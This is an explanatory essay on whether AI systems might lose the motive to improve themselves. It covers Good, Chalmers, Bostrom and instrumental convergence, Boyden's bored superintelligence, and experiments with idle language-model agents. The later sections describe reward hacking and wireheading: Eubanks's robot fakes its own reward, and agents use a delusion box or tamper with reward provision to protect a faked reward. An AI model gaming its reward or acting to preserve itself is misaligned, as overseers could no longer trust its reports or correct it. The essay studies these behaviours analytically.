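# Could AI progress stall because AI systems lose the motive to improve?

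## Why a system able to improve itself might not do so

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one in turn. Many AI forecasts depend on this process. If each system is a more capable designer than the one before, ability should rise far above the human level, perhaps within years. This rise is often called an intelligence explosion, or the singularity. Most doubts about it concern whether AI systems will be able to keep improving, since improvements may get harder to find or intelligence may have a ceiling. A less familiar doubt concerns motive, since a system might be able to build a better one (its successor) but have no reason to do so.

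### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good moves here from what the machine could do to what would happen, without giving the machine a reason to start designing. Elsewhere in the paper he drops even the conditional and writes that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines".

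In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) remarked that a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself" with a much better one. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger, so that nothing would have to replace it. That addresses selfishness, but it doesn't give a motive to a machine that sees no use in being better. The question does not come up in his earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, because people supply the motive. Good (1959) wrote there that once a machine is good enough, it "can be put to work designing an even better machine".

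### Chalmers's version, and what could block it

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument in a way that shows the gap between being able to improve and doing so. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive before long (he allowed centuries), AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He qualified each step with the words "absent defeaters".

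The last step is Good's reasoning in the form of a mathematical induction. Let AI₀ be the human designers and AI₁ the first AI+. Suppose some capacity G, such as programming ability, feeds on itself, so that each system can create one whose G is larger by at least a fixed factor δ:

G(AIₙ₊₁) ≥ δ · G(AIₙ), with δ greater than 1.

A hundredfold increase then takes log_δ 100 generations. If every generation is 10% better than its maker, that comes to 49.

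A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system, whether person or machine, from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers explained in a footnote that whoever has the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. By including the condition "absent defeaters", he therefore assumed that the systems have the motive. His proof establishes that a line of systems willing to continue would reach AI++, but leaves open whether they would be willing. He included the same condition in his gloss on Good, writing that the sequence follows "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of".

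Forty-nine generations require forty-nine designers in a row, the first of them human, who each want to build a better successor. If, for illustration, each had a 95% chance of continuing, independently of the others, the chance of an unbroken run would be about 8%. But the motives of successive systems are unlikely to be independent. Chalmers thought it natural for designers to pass on their values, so that people who value scientific progress build systems that value it, and those systems do the same. If so, most of the uncertainty is about whether the first few designers will want to continue.

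Chalmers sorted the ways in which an explosion might fail to happen into three kinds:

- **Structural obstacles** are limits on the capacity itself. Intelligence may have an upper bound close to the human level, humans may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish from one generation to the next.
- **Correlation obstacles** arise when the capacity that feeds on itself does not bring along the ones people care about. Programming ability might soar while the ability to solve scientific or social problems stays where it was.
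- **Manifestation obstacles** leave the capacity intact but unused. Chalmers divided these into situational defeaters, such as a war or a shortage of energy, and motivational defeaters, in which a system or its makers lack the motive to go on or have a motive not to.

He classed several different obstacles as motivational. Most humans might turn against building AI or AI+ as it came closer. Governments might prevent it by law, money or military force. AI+ systems might be disinclined to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they were intelligent enough to see that a successor was against their interests.

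Chalmers judged that "the most likely defeaters are motivational", though he thought it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters. He based this mostly on the weakness of the other candidates. He argued that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence, and that foreseeable energy supplies should last for many generations of AI+. Small differences in design ability also seem to matter a great deal among humans, since Alan Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's did not. None of this is direct evidence that AI systems would be unwilling to improve themselves. Chalmers also replied that a single AI+ with a strong wish to build greater ones might be enough to continue the progress if it came first.

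### The usual reason to expect the motive

Forecasters who pass over the gap generally have an answer to it, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts, Omohundro argued from microeconomic theory and made no assumptions about machine psychology. Take any system that pursues some goal rationally. More ability will help it, more resources will help it, and it will achieve nothing further if somebody destroys it. So it has reason to seek all of these, even though nobody programmed it to. Omohundro called such tendencies basic drives, and *Institutional AI* (2026) lists them as self-improvement, keeping one's goals intact, self-protection, the acquisition of resources and rational economic behaviour. Self-improvement here has a fairly exact meaning, which *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025)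 reports: a system redesigns itself to make better use of its resources in the service of its expected utility. (Expected utility is the value an agent places on each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability and added up.)

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument the form people now usually discuss. He began with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent has for its own sake. A superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. It need not be curious, ambitious, or interested in improving itself.

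The instrumental convergence thesis implies that an AI system may have a motive to improve itself even if self-improvement is not one of its final goals. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom held that a few instrumental goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One of these is cognitive enhancement. An agent that reasons better makes better decisions and is more likely to get what it wants, so even a system whose only final goal is to count grains of sand has a reason to become smarter.

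Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, he pointed out, although most people have good instrumental reasons to file one. The comparison matters here, because an instrumental reason is the result of weighing benefits against costs, and the weighing can come out the other way. Bostrom allowed that it sometimes would:

- An agent with reliable expert advice at hand may have little need of its own intelligence.
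- Intelligence and knowledge cost time, effort, storage and processing, and may not be worth the price.
- An agent's final goals may include being ignorant of certain facts.
- Where others are watching, an agent may do better by staying as it is, in order to keep a commitment, send a signal or satisfy somebody's preferences about what it knows.

Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A singleton, his term for a single decision-making agency with no rival at the highest level, might also leave a technology undeveloped because it foresaw no use for it, because development would take too many resources, or because the technology could threaten its stability.

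Bostrom claimed a very high value for cognitive enhancement only for an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, with the power to shape the future as it likes. Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion involve something like that agent. Bostrom's argument also gives an agent with a modest goal or many equals a reason to improve itself, but that agent's circumstances may cancel the reason.

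### A challenge to the inference, and a reply

In his 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow argued that even if something would help an agent, it does not follow that the agent will probably pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth to him, and would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve itself first if doing so would only delay the milk. Some defenders of instrumental convergence answer that a superintelligence would lose little by making such upgrades. Gallow replied that what counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants, so this answer assumes something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out.

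He then worked out what to expect of an agent when nobody knows what it wants. A function D assigns to every possible world W (every way things might turn out) a number D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies the agent. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ D(W) · P_A(W),

summed over all worlds, where P_A(W) is the probability of W on the supposition that the agent does A. Gallow treated the values D(W) as random draws. They have the same average for every world, they scatter symmetrically around it, and the draw for one world carries no information about the draw for another. Now compare "improve myself" with "carry on as I am". The difference between the two expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent, symmetric quantities, so it is symmetric around zero and is positive exactly as often as it is negative. The agent is as likely to prefer carrying on as improving.

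With more than two options, the odds can shift. If the desires follow a bell curve, the odds shift towards acts with more predictable results. An agent cannot easily foresee what it will choose after an upgrade, and Gallow took this as some reason to think it even less likely to seek cognitive enhancement. He did find some convergence elsewhere, in biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later.

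Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replied that there is some truth in convergence and tried to identify it. He described an agent's position by the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Suppose one choice leads to a position with every lottery that the alternative offers, and some others. An agent that maximises expected utility cannot do worse in that position. It does strictly better for some possible goals, and where the two positions tie it may pick either. So an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position with the larger set.

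Free information never shrinks an agent's set of options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. (Good published a closely related theorem about the value of free information in the 1960s.) Tarsney included information gained through cognitive self-improvement, when an agent learns to extract more from the evidence it already has. Tarsney also thought an agent could simply dislike seeking power, whatever the results, but an observer who knows nothing of its preferences has no more reason to expect that aversion than an attraction to power.

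The two results conflict less than it seems. Gallow's even odds apply to a one-off choice between acts with fixed consequences. Tarsney's agent gets to choose again after the upgrade, and Gallow also found a bias towards keeping options open in multi-stage choices. The main difficulty is that, as Tarsney conceded, almost every actual choice involves trade-offs, so a real agent will rarely face a position that contains everything the alternative does. In his view, convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power, and may help fairly little with agents that live among many others of similar strength. The first kind of agent is close to the special case Bostrom had singled out.

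More recently, David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, emphasized that agents have more than one goal. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Thorstad was disputing the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. His objection is weaker against self-improvement alone, since an upgrade need not conflict with anything else the system values. It is stronger when an upgrade does create such a conflict, for instance if the successor might not share the system's goals.

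Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a system could, without being irrational, abandon the goal that gave it a reason to improve, and it would then lose that reason.

So we can presume that goal-directed systems will make improvements that need few resources, but we have much less reason to presume they will make ones that need many resources or are risky. Gallow and Tarsney both modelled ignorance about a system's goals by treating them as drawn at random, but actual AI systems don't get their goals at random.

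### Three things called motivation

A system need not feel anything to have a "motive". Some people objected that machines could not be motivated because they felt no pleasure or pain, and Good answered in 1962 that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. Such behaviour is enough for the question of whether progress continues. Three things can lead an AI system to build a better one or keep it from doing so, and discussions of motive tend not to distinguish them.

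One reason a system able to improve itself might not do so is that it may have learned a different goal in training from the one its trainers intended. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Similarly, a system trained to build better successors could learn the wrong goal if training rewarded something that usually accompanied better successors and the system learned to pursue that instead.

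A system may also have no reason to improve itself if the instruction it has been given doesn't require it. Tarsney describes "language agents", in which a user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model draws up a plan, and software carries out the plan and adjusts it in response to results. Chalmers imagined an AI that performs the tasks people set it but "lacks goals of its own", though he doubted that AI development would stop at such systems. By Omohundro's reasoning, a system working on a task has a use for whatever ability the task requires, but the task may require no more than the system already has.

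The motive to improve a system can also come from the people who run it. This was the only motive in Good's 1959 version, where the machine designs a better machine because somebody puts it to work. Chalmers discussed this motive with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, and asked whether the American government might block AI or AI+ because of the risks. They generally agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first.

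An AI system may have a motive to improve when the people who control it have none, or the reverse. A system with no goals of its own will still design its successor if someone asks it to and pays for the computing time, and a system with a strong learned goal of improving will get nowhere once its owners cut the power. The reason progress stalls therefore depends on which motive is missing. If a robot stalls because it produces its own reward signal, the fault lies in what it has learned to pursue. An AI that has filled its order stops because it has finished its instructions. If AI companies ran out of rivals, their systems might be as ready as ever to do the research while nobody was willing to pay for it.

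## Edward Boyden's case: a superintelligence that sees no point in building a better one

Edward Boyden, a neuroengineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that predictions of an intelligence explosion overlooked the motivation needed to invent things. In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), he argued that intelligence has little effect on the world unless someone also pursues a goal doggedly, which can mean ignoring how grim reality looks, sometimes to the point of delusion. A machine might be intelligent but lack this doggedness. Boyden's example was Marvin, the robot in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who has an enormous intellect but no big goal, and mostly sits around and complains.

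Boyden described two ways in which such a machine could bring the process to a halt. It might calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, conclude that inventing an even smarter machine is pointless, and play video games for the rest of its existence. Or it might see so many possible courses of action that it never settles on one. A more intelligent being can imagine more options, but some of them will distract it from building a successor, the uncertainty of the world makes them hard to compare, and it can carry out only a few. Either way, the feedback loop "might quickly sputter out". (He added that false satisfactions can hijack a motive, as they do in addiction, and that a sense of pointlessness might explain why nobody has found aliens.)

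Boyden did not predict this outcome, but he found Marvin just as plausible as the driven machines of science fiction. He expected the sense of pointlessness to strike a machine that was "improperly motivated". He concluded that whoever builds a machine that can build better machines should also give it what he called motivation amplification, a lasting desire to give each new generation a motivation that sustains itself. Without that desire, a machine that wants to build a better one may build a successor that doesn't want to build anything. Boyden noted that people are not good at instilling such motivation, since few arts are harder than passing on the pursuit of a big idea to the next generation.

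### How fading motivation would end the process

Boyden took the idea of a fixed point from mathematics, where it means a value that a function returns unchanged. If you enter any positive number into a calculator and keep pressing the square-root key, the display approaches 1 and stays there, because the square root of 1 is 1. If you keep doubling the number instead, it never settles. Forecasts of a singularity assume that repeatedly building a better machine is like doubling, but Boyden argued that a repeated process can also behave like the square root. He imagined a society at a fixed point, peaceful and self-sustaining but extremely boring, in which lots of people watch videos on the Internet forever.

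A small model makes this more definite. It is only an illustration, and Boyden gave no numbers. Let Aₙ be the ability of generation n and mₙ its motivation, between 0 and 1. A fully motivated system builds a successor that is 50% more able, and a less motivated one achieves a proportionate part of that gain:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ × (1 + 0.5 × mₙ).

The first generation has an ability of 1 and full motivation. If motivation then halves with each generation, the gains are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, and ability levels off at about 2.4. If motivation stays constant, each gain is 50%, so ability exceeds 57 after ten generations and keeps rising.

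| How motivation changes | Ability after 10 generations | Ability in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Halves each generation | 2.4 | Levels off at 2.4 |
| Falls by a tenth each generation | 16.3 | Levels off at about 87 |
| Falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on | 3.7 | Rises without limit, ever more slowly |
| Stays the same | 57.7 | Rises without limit |

Ability levels off only if the motivations of all the generations have a finite sum. The sum is 2 if motivation halves each generation and 10 if it falls by a tenth. If motivation instead falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the sum is infinite and ability never stops rising, although it takes nearly 8,000 generations to grow a hundredfold. Motivation may therefore fade too late to prevent an explosion. If the first system were as good as a human researcher, a line of systems that levelled off at 87 times that ability would probably have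 changed the world before its motivation faded.

In this model, every state with zero motivation is a fixed point, whatever the machine's ability. Growth would therefore resume if somebody gave the last machine in the line a motive, but not if improvements had run out. The model also shows how much depends on the assumption that motivation fades, which Boyden supported with an intuition and a comparison with people.

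### Whether insight can remove a goal

Greater intelligence creates a serious danger of paralysis only if the machine will accept nothing less than the best possible successor. Twenty design choices with ten options each give 10²⁰ designs, far too many to compare. But the process continues as long as each successor is better than its maker, so the machine can set a deadline, try a few designs, and keep any that beats the current one. Distraction is a more serious possibility than paralysis. A distracted machine can still weigh its options and choose, but with more options in view, it may find one it prefers to building a successor.

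Whether the sun's eventual death matters to a machine depends on what the machine wants. If it wants to prove theorems, it has a few billion years to do so, and a smarter successor would prove more. The sun's death does matter if the machine wants to make something that lasts forever, but video games won't last forever either. Lowering the value of every option by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, and if every option is worth nothing, the machine has no preference among them. To prefer video games, it must want entertainment at least a little. Boyden's machine therefore stops because it has an unattainable goal, and when that fails, its minor desire for entertainment takes over.

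Defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as versatile as a human, will use its intelligence to achieve its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless", as the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) puts it. The review draws on the philosopher David Hume, who argued that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them.

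In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström considered a superintelligent machine whose goal is to maximise paperclip production and which is prompted to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. However carefully it considers the question, it still judges the answer by the number of paperclips. Switching goals would mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström accepted that superintelligent agents could reflect on their final goals and sometimes would. He thought this would rarely or never lead them to change those goals, except in special situations that involve other agents. For example, if a more powerful being could read a machine's source code and would cooperate only with machines that had a certain goal, adopting that goal might serve the machine's old one.

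*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The strong form holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal in every environment, while the weak form holds only that they are compatible in some environment. Environments that would lead an AGI to rewrite its own goal are counterexamples only to the strong form.

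Neither form of the thesis rules out Boyden's machine. Its only final goal could be watching television, or it could have several goals, all too weak to be worth much effort. The thesis counts against the claim that a machine would lose its motive by becoming smarter, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine had a strong motive to begin with.

Some writers reject the separation between intelligence and goals on which the thesis rests. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. An agent with that ability could form its own view of an assigned goal and resist it. A machine told to build its successor might then decline because it judged the project worthless. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a similar objection from biology. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an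 organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This gives Boyden only limited support, because if intelligence develops to help a being stay alive, an intelligent being will normally care about something.

The orthogonality thesis also allows a machine to lose its motive to improve. Suppose training has given it the goal of doing useful research, and it later comes to believe that a smarter successor would not be useful. It would then stop trying to build one, even though its goal had not changed. This could easily happen to a language model (a system trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next), because training shapes its beliefs and goals together in one network.

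Anyone who concludes that a superintelligence will keep its motive has to assume that it has a final goal which further learning leaves intact, that it judges any change of goal by its current goal, and that it can pass the goal on. A designer that wants some result has a good reason to give its successors the same goal, since that makes the result more likely. If the designer knows how to do this, motivation would stay constant in the model above. To conclude that the motive will disappear, one has to assume either that the machine can judge its goals by something other than those goals, or that its goals shift as its beliefs do. Boyden's outcome also requires that reflection lead the machine to see building a better one as pointless rather than worthwhile, and that this happen in nearly every system able to build a successor. As Chalmers noted, one exception might be enough to continue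 the line.

The possibility that a superintelligence might see no point in building a better one is therefore a weak reason to expect a stall. A stronger reason is that AI systems might never have much motivation to begin with, and researchers have begun to study how much current systems have.

### What language models do without a task

Several experiments have left language models running with nothing to do. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described one in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report that accompanied the model's release. Its researchers connected two copies of the model and told them something like "You have complete freedom". In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the copies almost always began to discuss consciousness and their own existence, then moved on to profuse thanks. Most conversations ended in talk of cosmic unity, Sanskrit,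 emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state towards which a process tends from many starting points. Two copies that keep sending each other blank messages are close to a fixed point in Boyden's sense. But the set-up contributed to this result, because copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, before they reached that state.

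For its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 such conversations with each of several models. The bliss state appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Other loops replaced it. Claude Opus 4.6 conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji 57% of the time, and 55% of Mythos Preview conversations ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. Some pairs set themselves a small task at the start and dropped it within a few turns. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still reaches the bliss state, as do Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. The results for Sonnet 4.5 may differ because of the paper's scoring, in which a language model sorted the dialogues into six phases and the last two counted as bliss.

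These models could only talk, but Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents lasting memory and a way to message a human operator. (An agent is a program that lets a large language model, or LLM, take actions.) He tested six models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, in three runs each. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became its starting point for the next. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it could do what it wanted.

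All 18 agents found something to do. Seven carried out projects, four ran experiments on their own thinking, and seven philosophised about their own nature. One o3 agent invented a variant of an algorithm based on ant colonies, in which negative pheromones mark routes to avoid. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program to test the idea, and found four bugs by tracing the program step by step, because it couldn't run it. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. None of the 18 asked the operator for more capabilities, although any of them could have. By Omohundro's reasoning, an agent with an ambitious project has a use for better tools, so the lack of requests is some evidence that the drive he described is weak in these models. But ten cycles may have been too few for the agents' limits to matter.

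In a much larger experiment, most agents did very little. Kozachek and Srivastava's *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed ten models in simulated public-service offices, such as a city allocating a budget, with records that contained real problems to solve. Of the 2,400 runs, each up to 50 turns long, 1,800 had an open-ended prompt such as "Do what you want." Agents read the records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs but produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7%. In 80.3% they wrote no file and continued until the turns or the time ran out, often rereading the same records. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, 86.0% of runs produced something. Results were similar in an almost empty environment, where 16.0% of open-ended runs were productive.

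The agents' stated reasons matter more for Boyden's case than the amount of inactivity. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, and in 0.8% it wrote that the files should stay as they were. About half of the runs produced neither a file nor a reason. These results look more like an assistant waiting for instructions than a mind that has judged the work futile. The agents also had no way to address a user, so a run in which the agent would have asked for instructions counted as inactive. The models, which included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and several small open models, were far from the strongest of 2026.

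A stronger model with a different prompt behaved differently. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no task. The agents climbed hills, built towers, invented a form of bowling and tested how thrown blocks fly. Some sometimes rested, answering the automatic request to continue with a single dot. The notes they kept made them better at things nobody had asked them to practise. In a later test, agents with their notes put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents without them. One agent built six towers with its full notes, but two after the researchers deleted every mention of a technique for making extra blocks.

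This is modest self-improvement, since only the notes changed, not the underlying model. It was also mostly a by-product of play, and it could hurt performance. One agent had wrongly noted that blocks do not stack reliably when placed, and it built taller towers once the researchers erased that note.

*OpenLife* (2026) describes a long-running experiment in which six AI agents came to send mostly unprompted messages. It is hard to tell how much of this motivation came from the model, because the agents' instructions described them as naturally curious and easily bored. The software they were built on normally tells an agent that it has "no independent goals" and should stay silent when idle. A few lines of instructions can apparently supply or suppress much of what looks like motivation, which makes Boyden's engineering problem easier for current systems than he may have expected.

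Cloos and colleagues also had a language model score how playful the agents were over ten hours. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored in between. If greater intelligence eroded motivation, the order should have been the reverse. The comparison covers only three models from one company, all instructed to be curious, so it can't settle what a superintelligence would do, but it shows no sign of the trend that Boyden's argument depends on.

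No agent in Szeider's runs or on the island tried to redesign its own model or build a successor, and none had the means to. But AI companies can assign such research as a task, and the models that sat idle in the simulated offices mostly followed instructions once they received them. For progress to stall as Boyden imagined, a system would have to see so little point in the work that it refused to do it, or did it badly, even when asked.

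## David Eubanks's case: a mining robot that rewards itself for ore it never dug

David Eubanks (2012), in *Is Intelligence Self-Limiting?*, imagined a robot that stops working even though, unlike Boyden's machine, it never gives up on its goal. Robot 0x2A digs rare minerals out of asteroids, with no people around. It can go to a repair shop, read its own designs, and make itself new parts and programs. An internal reward signal, something like joy, motivates it. The signal depends on how much ore it digs, how good the ore is, how much energy it uses and how much damage it suffers.

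At first the upgrades help 0x2A dig more ore, as the designers hoped. As it learns about its own design, it finds loopholes in the reward calculation that let it feel the joy of a good day's work while producing less. After another leap in ability, it learns to write numbers directly into the calculation's inputs. It can now register an enormous haul whenever it likes, so it has no reason to dig. In Eubanks's telling, it loses its intelligence too, pruning away more and more of itself until nothing functional remains.

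Researchers call the robot's last step wireheading. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the word to experiments from the 1950s, in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of looking for food. Exploiting a loophole, as 0x2A did earlier, is called reward hacking, and Africa and Ting treat wireheading as the special case in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. Designers can close a loophole by writing a better reward, but to prevent wireheading they have to keep the agent from controlling the reward signal at all.

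### A risk with every upgrade

Eubanks thought the robot's trick would work for any motive. A system that can redesign itself at will can always satisfy a motive by changing the signal, which is usually simpler than changing the world. He conjectured that every upgrade therefore carries some probability of a fatal decline, and that intelligence can't last above a certain level. He called this level the Frontier of Occam, because the robot picks the simplest solution.

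Eubanks gave no probabilities. If each upgrade carries a 5% risk of collapse, a system has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving 20 upgrades, and about half of such systems fail by the fourteenth. A constant risk like this is a serious obstacle but not a ceiling, because a lucky system can survive any number of upgrades. The risk has to rise as the system gets smarter to create a ceiling. A rising risk also fits Eubanks's reasoning better, because he blamed the collapse on the robot's growing understanding of its own design.

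| Risk of collapse | Number of upgrades | One line survives | At least one of ten lines survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% at every upgrade | 20 | 36% | 99% |
| 5% at every upgrade | 50 | 8% | 55% |
| 1% at the first upgrade, 2% at the second, and so on | 20 | 10% | 67% |
| 1% at the first upgrade, 2% at the second, and so on | 50 | Less than one in a million | Less than one in 100,000 |

The last column reflects an exception that Eubanks made himself. If individuals reproduce before they collapse, he wrote, a population can go on producing smarter members even though each of them eventually fails. Reproduction helps more than having ten separate lines. Suppose that every system which survives its upgrade builds two successors, each with the same 5% risk. The probability q that the whole family dies out satisfies

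q = 0.05 + 0.95 × q²,

because either the system collapses or both of its successors' families have to die out. The solution is about 0.053, so the family has a 95% chance of going on forever. With two successors each, extinction becomes certain only when the risk reaches 50%.

Software also has the advantage that people can keep the old version. If they notice each collapse and retry from the last working version, 20 successful upgrades take about 21 attempts on average. The collapse in Eubanks's story is fatal because nobody is on the asteroid to notice it.

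These figures all assume that the lines fail independently. Eubanks pointed out that a population whose members share limited resources and depend on one another succeeds or fails as a whole. He considered human civilisation such a system, where money plays the role of pain and joy, and counterfeiting is a way of faking the signal. Many AI developers measure progress with the same benchmarks, so if a benchmark is flawed, ten lines of systems that all pursue a high score on it may fail in the same way.

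### The missing aliens

Eubanks argued that if civilisations could keep getting smarter and set up colonies before they collapsed, their descendants should have spread across the galaxy by now, but there is no sign of them. He supposed that stars became hospitable about 10 billion years ago and that the first advanced civilisation took another 4 billion years to appear, which leaves 6 billion years for expansion. To occupy 300 billion stars in that time, the number of inhabited systems would have to double 38 times, or once every 157 million years. Eubanks reckoned that a ship slower than light could reach a neighbouring star within some tens of thousands of years. Even if the galaxy had only just filled up, it would have filled thousands of times more slowly than travel allows. He admitted that the evidence was thin, but concluded that collapse is far more likely than successful reproduction.

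The absence of aliens is at most very weak evidence for Eubanks's conjecture. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that another civilisation arose, which may never have happened. If none did, the empty sky is no evidence about what happens to the motives of advanced civilisations. If some did, we might see no aliens because they destroyed themselves in wars, preferred to stay at home, or built machines that became bored, as in Boyden's account. Eubanks's argument also assumes that the collapsed machines would be inconspicuous. A machine that faked its reward and then gathered energy to protect the fake, as some researchers expect, might be as visible as one that was still mining.

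### The delusion box

A year before Eubanks's essay, Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out which kinds of agent would behave like 0x2A. They studied idealised agents that always find the best action given what they know, which no real computer can do. They put a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, a program the agent writes that can change what it observes. If the world produces an observation o and the agent has programmed the box with the function d, the agent sees d(o). At first the box changes nothing.

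Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents that want different things:

- A reinforcement-learning agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation and wants as much of it as possible. It sets the box to show a reward of 1 every time.
- A goal-seeking agent wants to observe that it has reached some goal, preferably soon. It uses the box when faking the observations takes fewer steps than reaching the goal.
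- A prediction-seeking agent wants to guess correctly what it will observe next, so it has the box produce something easy to guess.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to learn as much as it can about its environment. It can't learn anything from observations that it wrote itself, so it doesn't keep using the box.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, they also calculated how sure it has to be that the box exists. Call that probability P, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if there is a box but it does honest work instead. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that honest work earns the full reward wherever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

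P > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that earns half the maximum by honest work cheats by the time it is 67% sure that cheating will work, and one that earns 90% of the maximum cheats by the time it is 91% sure. Upgrades make 0x2A a better miner, so it has less to gain from cheating, but they also make it surer that cheating will work. As long as honest mining earns less than the maximum, 0x2A will cheat once it is sure enough.

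Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Such an agent would always have a use for more ability, but it would have no use for ore. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining what an agent values in terms of its model of the world instead of its inputs, which would suit a miner better. 0x2A would then predict that overwriting its ore counter would produce no extra ore, and it would reject the plan. This works only if the model is accurate, but an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, like the person in the paper's example who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

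### Whether a wireheading machine would stop improving

If 0x2A does fake its reward, it might still maintain itself, because breaking down would end that reward. Ring and Orseau studied agents whose code the environment could alter or delete. They found that, under some simplifying conditions, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It needs to fake only its reward, so it can still watch the rest of the world for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can't do this, because they have to replace their observations with invented ones.

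Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) warned about this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen and Hutter explained the argument for a general audience in The Decoder, using a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera shows the number to an agent, which learns to maximise it. The agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view, so it can't tell which of them matters. If it can easily test this, it will, for example by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which shows that the camera's view is what matters. From then on, the agent works to keep a 1 in the camera's view.

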